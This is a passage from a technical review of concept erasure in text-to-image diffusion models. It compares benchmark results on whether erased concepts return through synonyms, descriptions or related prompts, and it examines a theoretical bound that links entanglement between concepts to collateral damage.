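$$W'=W+\frac{W(c^*-c)\,c^{\top}}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}.$$

For a description with end-of-text embedding $e$, the output becomes

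$$W'e=We+\frac{c^{\top}e}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}\;W(c^*-c).$$

The fraction measures how much the description overlaps with the name. The edit redirects the description more strongly as the overlap grows, from no effect when there is none to almost as strongly as it redirects the name when there is a lot. An edit aimed only at a name can therefore stop a description from working while leaving the link between the concept and its features intact.

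### Names and descriptions in EMMA

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares five kinds of prompt on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 brand logos and 7 categories of unsafe content. Two of the five kinds contain the concept's name. A name prompt is a plain request such as "an image of cat". A prefix prompt attaches another word to the name, as in "cutecat", and each concept has ten of these.

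The other three kinds of prompt omit the concept's name. Variants are synonyms and nicknames, such as "kitten", again ten per concept. Celebrities and styles have no variants, because proper names rarely have synonyms. ChatGPT also wrote five short descriptions of each concept and expanded them into five long ones. Every model generated 30 images per prompt, and a classifier chosen for each domain checked them for the concept.

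To check the descriptions, Wei and colleagues gave 94 of them to four native English speakers, who chose the concept from five options. Two of the wrong options looked similar to the right one and two were random. The participants chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. Accuracy was 100% for objects and logos but 80% for styles. The check shows that people can identify the concept from the text, but it doesn't show which part of the text they relied on.

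The study covered ESD, UCE, MACE and two further methods. Concept Ablation (CA) trains the model to treat the target like a broader concept, such as "animal" for "cat". Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains it to pay no attention to the target's name. FMN started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others from version 1.4, so each needs its own baseline. Wei and colleagues report the percentage of images in which the concept is absent, and subtracting that from 100 gives the detector rate. For objects, the detector rates were:

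| Model | Name | Prefix | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| CA | 83.5 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Original 2.1 | 92.7 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| FMN | 94.2 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.8 |

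MACE almost completely suppressed objects when the prompt named them, but they appeared in 29.5% of images when the prompt was a long description, which is 38% of the original model's rate for the same descriptions. The share was 50% for ESD and 34% for UCE. CA and FMN barely suppressed objects even when the prompt named them, so their results for descriptions are not evidence of what unlearning leaves behind.

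UCE was worse than MACE at suppressing names but slightly better at suppressing long descriptions. UCE also cut the detector rate for those descriptions by two thirds, although it edits only the matrices that process text. The overlap formula predicts this if many descriptions have embeddings similar to the name's.

The other domains look quite different:

| Domain and prompt | Original 1.4 | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE | Original 2.1 | FMN |
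|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles: name | 67.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 52.5 | 23.8 |
| Styles: prefix | 47.4 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 30.7 | 20.9 |
| Styles: short | 18.6 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| Styles: long | 10.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Logos: name | 42.7 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 42.8 | 24.2 |
| Logos: prefix | 20.6 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
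| Logos: variant | 15.2 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Logos: short | 20.0 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| Logos: long | 15.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| Celebrities: name | 89.7 | 29.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 90.5 | 78.0 |
| Celebrities: prefix | 75.3 | 32.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 74.2 | 49.9 |
| Celebrities: short | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| Celebrities: long | 7.5 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
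| Unsafe content: name | 52.9 | 40.5 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| Unsafe content: prefix | 45.4 | 30.6 | 15.9 | 41.5 | 24.7 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Unsafe content: variant | 43.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 | 41.8 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 36.7 |
| Unsafe content: short | 24.7 | 22.1 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 29.8 | 29.0 |
| Unsafe content: long | 39.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 43.9 | 40.4 |

Low rates after unlearning can mislead when the original model's rates were also low. Long descriptions evoked an artist's style in 10.9% of the original model's images and 6.9% after MACE, so 63% of the response survived, compared with 5% of the response to the name. With celebrities there was almost nothing to suppress, because the original model rarely drew the right person from a description. CA raised the rate for short descriptions from 4.0% to 9.3%, which suggests that small differences at this level mean little.

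Wei and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods fully eliminates a concept. Their object results support the claim that the models can still draw unlearned objects, but don't establish why, partly because the study includes no reference model and partly because the object classifier was less accurate on unlearned models' images.

### Selecting descriptions that work

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) screens out descriptions that fail even in the original model. GPT-4o writes a prompt related to the concept without naming it. The original Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the prompt, and the test keeps the prompt only if the concept appears. Otherwise GPT-4o tries again, for up to five rounds. For four of the 18 concepts, including Pikachu, the researchers wrote the prompts by hand.

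The score for a prompt $p$ compares the original model's image $f(p)$ with the unlearned model's image $f_C(p)$:

$$M_2=\lambda\,\cos\bigl(E(f(p)),\,E(f_C(p))\bigr).$$

Here $E$ is an image encoder, and $\lambda$ is 0 if automated checks find the concept in the unlearned model's image and 1 if they don't. A high score means the concept is gone and the rest of the picture has changed little.

ESD, MACE and UCE scored 0.302, 0.473 and 0.579 on objects, the same order as for EMMA's long descriptions, but only 0.178, 0.294 and 0.333 on styles. When the prompt named the artist, all eleven methods in the study scored above 0.92 on a related measure. Fuchi and Takagi infer that rephrasing easily recovers styles. The three methods did better on characters and logos, at 0.460, 0.678 and 0.640. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that these are harder to evoke indirectly, and that the resulting images vary more.

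These scores are not detector rates. Even perfect unlearning would give a score below 1, because removing the concept changes the picture. For prompts that name the concept, the measure compares captions instead of images, so part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.3 may come from the change of measure.

Screening the prompts also has a drawback, because it favours the wording that evokes the concept most strongly. After Fuchi and Takagi erased Van Gogh's style with SPM, a method that adds small trained modules to the network, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced his style. But that phrase contains the title of one of his best-known paintings, so it works much like another name. A prompt can also pass screening by luck, so the original model's rate should be measured on new images, not the ones used for screening.

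### Unlearning more than one wording

If other phrases still produce a concept after one phrase is unlearned, an obvious remedy is to train on more phrases. Pham and colleagues' Diversified Unlearning does this by adding contexts to the concept's name. For training methods such as ESD, it uses about twenty prompts, like "a photo of Mario fighting". For UCE, it mixes a little of a related phrase's embedding into the name's embedding. The name keeps 99.9% of the weight because mixing in more of the related phrase badly damaged other concepts.

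Plain ESD and the diversified version, which adds contexts to the training prompts, each worked better on prompts that resembled their own training prompts. In a test with five objects, plain ESD kept the target out of the classifier's top five guesses in 93.4% of images from the simplest prompts, but in only 64.4% when the prompt placed the object in a scene. The diversified version did so in 69.2% of images from the simplest prompts and 86.4% of those from the scene prompts.

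All these prompts contain the name. To test without it, Pham and colleagues described Mario as a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, thick moustache, blue overalls and white gloves. A vision-language model then rated how closely each image resembled him, and they converted the ratings to percentages, where lower means better unlearning. A base method called Adversarial Preservation scored 38.13, and its diversified version scored 33.75. Averaged over five kinds of prompt, four of which name Mario, the scores were 12.70 and 8.60.

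Diversifying the training prompts lowered the overall score by about a third, but lowered the score on prompts that omit the name by only about a ninth. Training on more uses of a character's name does little to stop the model from generating that character from a description. Training on feature prompts might do more, but it would also risk damaging other characters with red hats and moustaches.

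### Four kinds of wording

Leaving out a name does not make a description visual. The Mario prompt also mentions the Mushroom Kingdom, where his games take place, and Nintendo, which makes them. Benchmarks mix at least four kinds of wording, and each reaches the concept by a different association:

| Wording | Examples | What it means if the concept returns |
|---|---|---|
| Alias or subtype | "kitten" for a cat, "stealth bomber" for an airplane | another name still works |
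| Typical setting | Arles for Van Gogh, the Mushroom Kingdom for Mario | places or objects that often accompany the concept still evoke it |
| Behaviour or function | a playful companion that wants a walk, for a dog | what the concept does or is for still evokes it |
| Visual features | thick brushstrokes, a red hat with blue overalls | words for its appearance still evoke it, or the model assembles it from them |

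Aliases can greatly increase how often an erased concept is detected without involving visual features at all. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write 50 paraphrased prompts for each of ten classes of animals and vehicles. With simple prompts, a detector found the erased class in an average of 17.1% of images for both ESD and UCE. With the paraphrases, the rates rose to 39.9% for ESD and 42.4% for UCE, even though the original model's rate fell from 96.1% to 87.9%.

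One of the airplane prompts asks for a stealth bomber, which gives a more specific name instead of describing an airplane's features. After unlearning with UCE, paraphrases brought back automobiles in 79.3% of images but cats in only 16.0%, about the same rate as when the prompt named cats. Huang and colleagues argue that such methods fail to account for a jeep being a kind of car. The paraphrase test therefore partly measures how far unlearning spreads to related names.

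EMMA's dog description is mostly about behaviour (loyalty, energy and eagerness for a game or a walk), and its only visible detail is a wagging tail. The Van Gogh description includes impasto (thickly applied paint) and contrasting colours, but it also includes starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees, and Arles and Saint-Rémy, two places where he painted. Captions of his paintings often contain these words. If his style returns, the place names alone could explain it, so the result does not isolate the effect of the visual features.

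A cleaner prompt would describe only the paint and colours, and apply them to something Van Gogh never painted, such as an airport. People could then sort each phrase into one of the four kinds before giving the prompt to any model. The instructions to the language model also matter. For objects, Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a description that avoided the word for the object, so it could describe anything. For logos, they told it to focus on visual features or recognisable style.

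Logos are therefore the closest EMMA comes to a test with feature prompts. Generation from descriptions also survived unlearning better for logos than for objects, styles or celebrities, though not as well as for unsafe content. After ESD, UCE or MACE, the detection rate was 66% to 74% of the original model's for descriptions, but only 15% to 24% for names. This would be consistent with unlearning that broke the link from the name to the logo but not the links from the descriptive words. However, the original model drew the right logo from a description in at most a fifth of images, and many logos are simple enough to draw just by following the description.

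### Could the model be composing the concept?

The main objection to feature prompts is that the unlearned model could produce the concept by combining parts it was supposed to keep, without any remaining link specific to that concept. For example, a model that has never seen a zebra but knows horses and stripes might draw a striped horse on request, and a classifier might call it a zebra. The problem is worst for concepts that are easy to describe completely, such as the Converse logo, which is mostly a star inside a circle.

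None of the benchmarks above can rule this out, because they compare unlearned models only with the original model, which knows the concept. Measuring how well a model could produce the concept through composition alone requires a reference model that never learned the concept.

Another check is whether the unlearned model adds features of the concept that the prompt leaves out. Suppose the prompt asks only for a horse-shaped animal with black and white stripes. Real zebras also have a short upright mane that continues the stripes, a dark muzzle and a tufted tail. A model that merely paints stripes on a horse would probably give it a long, falling mane. If the unlearned model keeps adding the zebra's mane and muzzle, composition becomes a poor explanation. It is still possible, since wild asses also have upright manes, so the reference model should be tested with the same prompt.

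### Changing one feature at a time

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Three models draw zebras from descriptions: the original, an unlearned version, and a reference model trained on the same pictures minus every zebra. The prompts combine up to three features, namely a horse-shaped body, black and white stripes, and a short upright mane. Where a prompt omits a feature, it contains a neutral phrase of similar length instead, such as "in bright daylight", because the end-of-text embeddings respond to the whole prompt. All three models use the same set of starting noises. The percentages of images that show a zebra are:

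| Features in the prompt | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| body | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| body, stripes | 80 | 50 | 35 |
| body, stripes, mane | 96 | 78 | 40 |
| stripes, mane | 70 | 45 | 12 |
| body, mane | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Without the reference model, 78% would look like clear proof that the concept survived. But the reference model reaches 40% without ever having seen a zebra, so composition could account for about half of the result. The effects of single features help to explain the rest. For model $m$, the effect of removing feature $i$ from the full description is

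$$\Delta_m(i)=P_m(\text{zebra}\mid\text{all features})-P_m(\text{zebra}\mid\text{all except }i).$$

Removing the body lowers the rate by 26 points in the original model, 33 in the unlearned model and 28 in the reference model. These effects are similar because any picture needs a horse-shaped body to pass as a zebra, so they provide little evidence about unlearning. Removing the mane lowers the rate by 28 points in the unlearned model but only 5 in the reference model. The reference model can draw an upright mane, but it never learned to associate one with the rest of a zebra. The 23-point difference is evidence of an association that the unlearned model kept from its training on zebras.

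Removing the mane from the prompt lowers the original model's rate of drawing zebras by only 16 points, less than it lowers the unlearned model's. This is a ceiling effect. The original model already draws a zebra 80% of the time without the mane, so adding the mane can raise the rate by at most 20 points. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, correct for this by giving more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the mane's effect is 1.79 in the original model, 1.27 in the unlearned model and 0.21 in the reference model. By this measure, unlearning weakened the association by a little under a third.

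Adding features gives similar results. Describing the body alone has almost no effect in any model. Adding stripes raises the rate by 76 points in the original model, 49 in the unlearned model and 35 in the reference model. The order in which features are added matters, because a mane may only help once the prompt includes stripes. A full study would test all eight combinations of features and several phrasings of each feature, with enough images to distinguish real differences from chance.

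The difficult part is obtaining the reference model without full retraining. With less compute, researchers could teach an existing model an invented creature from a set of pictures, then unlearn it, and use the original model as the reference. However, a concept learned in a short session may be easier to remove than one learned from millions of captioned images.

If the unlearned model matched the reference model on every row, composition would be enough to explain the zebras it generates. The link between the concept and its features could still be intact, though, because unlearning may only have stopped text prompts from reaching the concept.

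## Features shared with other concepts

Horses share their long muzzles and hooves with donkeys and zebras, so unlearning horses has to leave these features in the model and only stop them from combining into a horse. But the network may process horses and donkeys with much the same activations, an overlap called entanglement. If it does, a change aimed at one will probably disturb the other.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang and colleagues measure entanglement between concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and derive a lower bound on how much unlearning one concept must affect those entangled with it. If their argument holds, no method can completely remove the concept of a horse without changing how the model processes donkeys.

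### Activation regions and their overlap

For each prompt $p$, the researchers record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoising network, at step 25 of 50, and average it over all positions in the picture. This gives a single vector, $\Phi(p)$. The activation region of a concept $c$ contains the vectors of all prompts that make the original model draw it:

$$\mathcal R_c=\{\Phi(p):\ \text{the image for } p \text{ shows } c\}.$$

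Isolated points have no volume, so the definition widens each one into a ball of radius $\rho$, which turns $\mathcal R_c$ into $\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its widened region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\bigl(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\ne u}\mathcal R_c^{(\rho)}\bigr)}{\operatorname{vol}\bigl(\mathcal R_u^{(\rho)}\bigr)} .$$

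A value of 0 means the target shares none of its region with other concepts, and a value of 1 means it shares the whole region.

Volumes are impractical to compute in such a high-dimensional space, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They write 50 prompts per concept, identical except for the concept's name. For each target they propose ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated controls, and keep the candidates whose average vector is close to the target's. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between pairs of the target's own vectors. The estimate, $\hat\kappa$, is the share of the target's 50 vectors that lie within $\rho$ of at least one neighbour's vector. All distances are cosine distances, which compare the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths.

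The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, donkeys 41% and zebras 30%. Each of the castle's six neighbours, which include palaces and cathedrals, covers only 5% to 12% of the castle vectors.

Many of the animal neighbours, however, are not separate concepts. A mare is a horse, and all five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs. A high $\hat\kappa$ for dogs therefore gives little information about features that dogs share with other animals. But category membership does not fully explain high $\hat\kappa$ values, because the neighbours of "snake" are also all snakes and its $\hat\kappa$ is only 0.37.

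### A lower bound on the change

The theorem relates two quantities, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. Unlearning is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt makes the unlearned model draw the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. The second quantity, $\gamma$, limits how far, on average, unlearning may move the activations of prompts for other concepts.

Two assumptions connect them. The first is smoothness: a small change in activations can change the probability of drawing the target only slightly. If $g$ is that probability, $\theta$ the original model and $\hat\theta$ the unlearned one, then for some constant $L$

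$$\bigl|g(\theta,p)-g(\hat\theta,p)\bigr|\le L\,\bigl\|\Phi_\theta(p)-\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p)\bigr\|_2 ,$$

and the same must hold between different prompts. The second assumption is that robust unlearning moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta>0$.

The proof has three steps:

1. Before unlearning, a prompt in the horse region draws a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By smoothness, its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, so this is a floor for $\Delta$.
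2. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. The proof assumes that at least the same share of the other concepts' prompts fall in this overlap. Each of them moves by at least $\Delta$, so the average movement over all the other concepts' prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.
3. Putting the floor from step 1 into step 2 gives

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

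To estimate $L$, the researchers varied prompts in the original model and compared how much the activations and the concept's probability changed. The largest change in probability they saw was 0.174 per unit of activation distance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, unlearning dogs must then move other concepts' activations by an average of at least $0.89\times0.95/0.174\approx4.9$ units, compared with 1.5 for castles. If a method can move other concepts' activations by only 1 unit on average, $\varepsilon$ can't fall below 0.36 for castles or 0.80 for dogs, which means some prompt would still produce a dog at least 80% of the time.

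### How much the assumptions carry

The bound limits how far the model's activations move, not how badly it draws donkeys. A reference model trained without horses could draw perfect donkeys with quite different activations, so its $\gamma$ would be large even though it had lost nothing worth keeping. Smoothness doesn't rule this out, because it implies only that small movements have small effects. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model could lose horses entirely and still draw good donkeys.

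Step 2 is the weakest part of the proof. The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, but the proof uses it as a share of the other concepts' prompts. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 1, of which 0.81 overlaps with other concepts, and those concepts together fill a volume of 20. If their prompts are spread evenly, about 4% fall in the overlap, while the proof needs 81%. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix and justify it by roughly even sampling, but sampling evenly gives the smaller figure.

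Widening the regions causes a related problem. A donkey prompt within distance $\rho$ of a horse prompt need not produce a horse, and robust unlearning requires no change to a prompt that never produced one. Under the smoothness assumption, the donkey prompt produces a horse with probability at least $1-L\rho$, so the movement it requires is only $(1-\varepsilon)/L-\rho$. If $\rho$ is small enough for this correction to be negligible, the donkey prompt must already produce horses nearly every time, which is implausible for "donkey", though plausible for "mare".

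The constant $L$ is also uncertain. It is estimated as the steepest slope among a few hundred pairs of prompts, which can only underestimate the steepest slope overall, and a larger $L$ weakens the bound. The measurement covers only the original model, whereas the proof compares the original with the unlearned one.

A second estimate of $L$ is about 0.0034. To get it, the researchers measured how far STEREO, the method trained to resist recovery, moved neighbours' activations, and calculated the $L$ that would put STEREO exactly on the bound. The results for the five targets differed by only 7.8%, which they take as support for the theorem. They attribute the fiftyfold gap between the two estimates to the difference between local and global behaviour. But the smaller estimate comes from a different layer and was made without averaging over positions, which alone makes distances larger.

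The agreement between targets also depends on combining movements from this later layer with $\hat\kappa$ from the middle one. At the later layer, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats. With these values, the implied $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles, so it is no longer constant across targets. The castle's $\hat\kappa$ ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across the six layers tested, and in the middle layer it is 0.77 at step 10. The broad ranking is more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between layers.

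The assumption of a minimum displacement concerns every prompt in the region, but the evidence for it consists of averages. Six methods that unlearned horses moved the activations of horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units on average, and moved those of pony, donkey and deer prompts further than those of castle and car prompts. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding during generation, is also an awkward case, because it can evidently suppress a concept without moving a given layer much. It suppressed castles in 98% of images whose prompts named them, but the researchers left it out of the later-layer measurements because its effect there was too small to measure.

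### What thirteen methods did

The experiments are more informative than the bound. For each target, Wang and colleagues tested indirect prompts as well as the name. They collected words that often occur in captions with the target, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for horses, and wrote prompts from these words without the name. A classifier then chose one of 65 labels for each image. For neighbours, the score is the share of correct labels relative to the original model's share. The table gives averages over five targets for eleven of the thirteen methods:

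| Method | What it does | Target found when named (%) | Target found from context (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 100 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | edits the text matrices | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | alters the prompt's embedding | 17.4 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | fine-tunes cross-attention | 19.3 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| EraseDiff | fine-tunes for erasure and retention together | 20.6 | 17.4 | 73.4 |
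| AdvUnlearn | fine-tunes against adversarial prompts | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | filters the prompt's embedding | 8.6 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | suppresses SAE units | 21.6 | 27.6 | 59.0 |
| SLD | steers each denoising step | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | fine-tunes the most relevant weights | 6.3 | 12.8 | 58.4 |
| RECE | repeats UCE's edit | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | fine-tunes against recovery | 1.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

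STEREO nearly eliminated indirect recovery but preserved only 18.0% of neighbours. SEOT preserved 85.1%, but the target returned in 24.5% of images from indirect prompts. The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, are designed to protect related concepts. TRUST came closest to a good compromise, with the target appearing in 5.8% of images from prompts that named it and 76.4% of neighbours preserved. For CPE, the figures were 0.4% and 71.9%. No method averaged both below 10% for named targets and above 80% for preserved neighbours.

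The average for indirect prompts hides large differences between targets. In the original model, these prompts produced cats in 96.0% of images, dogs in 27.0% and castles in 9.5%. SEOT's 30.0% for dogs is therefore not a reduction. UCE's average of 10.5% must come almost entirely from one target, because its standard deviation of 23.4 is nearly the largest possible for five percentages with that average. An average over prompts also understates the theorem's $\varepsilon$, which concerns the most effective prompt.

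Words such as "jockey" and "racetrack" describe a horse's usual setting, so they don't test the link between the concept and its visual features. Some of the words used for the castle, such as "turret", do name visible parts, but the prompts mix them with "knight" and "medieval".

The damage to neighbours grows with $\hat\kappa$ for STEREO, but not for ESD:

| Target | $\hat\kappa$ | Neighbours preserved by ESD (%) | Neighbours preserved by STEREO (%) |
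|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 83.0 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 87.4 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 81.1 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 58.0 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 93.5 | 1.8 |

ESD did the least damage to neighbouring concepts when erasing dogs, its most entangled target, perhaps partly because it still drew dogs in 25% of the images whose prompts named them. STEREO badly damaged the castle's neighbours even though they shared few features with it, which is possible because the overlap gives only a lower bound on damage. The researchers added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars to fill the gap in overlap between castles and cats. Averaged over four methods, preservation of neighbouring concepts fell steadily as the estimated overlap $\hat\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

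The labels make all these scores harder to interpret. If someone asks for a dog and the unlearned model draws a recognisable labrador, the classifier can label it "labrador", which counts as successful unlearning. If STEREO stops drawing labradors, that counts as damage. Someone who wants dogs gone would call the first result a failure and the second a success. For dogs, then, much of the apparent trade-off may come from how the benchmark defines "dog". The results for donkeys and zebras after unlearning horses don't have this problem, and the paper's example images show STEREO spoiling donkeys that ESD leaves intact.

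Newer models show similar damage, although the role of $\hat\kappa$ is less clear. On Stable Diffusion XL, ESD preserved 90.9% of neighbours for cats, 85.0% for castles and 77.1% for dogs, so preservation fell as $\hat\kappa$ rose from 0.65 to 0.72 to 0.92. This evidence covers only one method and three concepts, and the castle's value had risen from 0.27 in the older model. Flux has no equivalent cross-attention layer, and a substitute measure gave almost complete overlap even between aeroplanes and teapots. The bound remains untested on Flux, but ESD preserved only 35.6% to 40.5% of neighbours there, compared with over 95% of unrelated concepts.

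The overlap doesn't have to start in the text encoder. The same estimator detected no overlap in Flux's T5 encoder for any of the five targets, but complete overlap in Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP embeddings for nine of ten concepts. If the damage on Flux comes from entanglement, the denoising network probably creates much of that entanglement.

### Similar concepts in EMMA and I-CARE

EMMA, the benchmark of names and descriptions, also tests concepts that resemble the target, and compares them with random ones from the same domain. Its object classes are separate, such as bicycles and motorbikes, so it mostly avoids the labrador problem. These are the shares of images in which Wei and colleagues found the requested concept after unlearning another:

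| Model | Random objects (%) | Similar objects (%) | Random styles (%) | Similar styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

Similar objects lose 7 to 13 points more than random ones. ESD and UCE cause heavy losses even among random styles, so much of the damage is not specific to similar styles. MACE left 36.9% of random logos and 34.7% of similar ones, a smaller gap than in the original model (43.5% and 39.2%).

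A much larger set of measurements suggests that similarity is a poor guide to which concepts will be damaged when another is unlearned. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) call this damage interference. They unlearned 100 dog breeds, 100 scenes and 100 people one at a time with each of three methods, then tested each of the 900 resulting models on every other concept in the same group. No concept in a group contains another, so damage to one breed after unlearning a different breed is collateral damage.

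None of the four similarity measures, one of which used the model's activations, predicted interference well across groups and methods. Even one of the stronger correlations, for scenes unlearned with a method called SPARE, was −0.278, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Similarity was better at identifying the worst cases. In 56 of 100 scenes unlearned with SPARE, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

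The researchers mistakenly used different random seeds for the images from before and after unlearning, which made these measurements noisier. They corrected this for breeds but not for scenes or people. They also report that, for 2.7% of the unlearned concepts, unlearning improved similar concepts by a statistically significant amount. With four similarity measures to choose from, chance alone could produce about that many.

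A small experiment in the same study bears directly on whether damage is unavoidable. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to unlearn football fields three times, each time with different images to protect other scenes. The score is the change in how well CLIP matches the pictures to the scene's name:

| Scene | Standard images | Only sports venues | No sports venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (unlearned) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
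| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |

Protecting other sports venues almost eliminated the damage to them, and the football field still lost more than in the standard run. The original model's entanglement was the same in all three runs, so entanglement alone can't determine how much similar scenes are damaged. This suggests that the choice of what to protect can matter a great deal, but it doesn't refute the bound, because the experiment used only names and measured images instead of activations.

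After UCE unlearned giant schnauzers, a prompt for one still produced a large dog, but without the breed's long beard and prominent eyebrows. The four other breeds most affected were the four most similar to the giant schnauzer, and two of them, the Russian black terrier and the bouvier des Flandres, were affected more than the schnauzer itself. The model seems to have kept the features common to all dogs and lost those shared by the bearded breeds. But UCE changes only the matrices that process text, so the model may still be able to generate the beard, just not from those breeds' names. Prompting it for a bearded dog without naming a breed, or giving it a partial image of one, would help distinguish between these explanations.

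### Attributes that move to another object

The beard disappeared with its concept, but the SEE benchmark tests for the opposite case, in which an attribute stays in the picture after its object has gone. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built it from 79 everyday objects in 11 broader categories, combining each object with up to three attributes (size, colour and material). This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They tested six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) with four images per prompt.

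The test for attribute leakage uses prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the unlearned one, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". In one example, the image had no couch and showed two blue potted plants. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of the original model's images. After unlearning, the rate was higher, ranging from 52.1% for UCE to 61.1% for SPM. Three other automatic judges gave nearly the same results.

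Attention maps suggest how this happens. When the prompt contained "wooden bench" and "bird", the original model applied "wooden" to the bench. After unlearning removed the bench, the model applied "wooden" to the bird instead and drew a wooden bird.

The word "wooden" therefore still produces wood when the bench is missing. This is evidence that a feature can survive apart from a concept it used to accompany, but only in a weak sense, because blue and wooden are optional properties of a couch or a bench and the model needs both for many other things. A couch is made up of cushions, arms and a back, and SEE doesn't test whether those features appear elsewhere. Leakage also doesn't show whether cushions still make a couch more likely, which is what the feature link requires.

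Leakage might not depend on unlearning. Once the couch is missing, "blue" may attach to whatever remains, as it might in the original model if the prompt asked for a blue object with a meaningless name. Running that prompt on the original model would be a simple control. The methods that removed the target most often did not leak the most, although this explanation might lead one to expect that. RECE left the target with its attribute in 24.4% of images and leaked in 57.3%, while SPM left it in 33.0% and leaked in 61.1%.

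A more revealing test would use features that belong to the concept. Researchers could prompt a model that has unlearned horses with "a horse and a cow". If the cow had a horse's mane and long muzzle more often than in a reference model, the word "horse" would still be producing horse features, even though the model no longer combined them into a horse.

SEE's other main result concerns evasion, in which a more specific prompt brings back what the model was supposed to have unlearned. Saha and colleagues unlearned a whole category, such as vehicles, and then asked for its members, such as "car" or "red car". Vehicles appeared in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, compared with 95.7% for the original model. For kitchen items the rate fell further, from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%. These results show that a more specific name still works, as "stealth bomber" does for an airplane, but they provide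 almost no evidence about whether wheels and windscreens still evoke a car.

Adding attributes to a prompt can also bring back the target. In the paper's example, all six methods suppressed "bird", but the models still drew a red bird when prompted for one. Across all prompts that contained the unlearned object, with or without attributes, the detection rate fell from 92.7% to between 23.1% and 34.4%, and it was higher for prompts that differed more from the one unlearned. This partial suppression also reduced recognition of other concepts from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, with the largest drops for those closest to the target.

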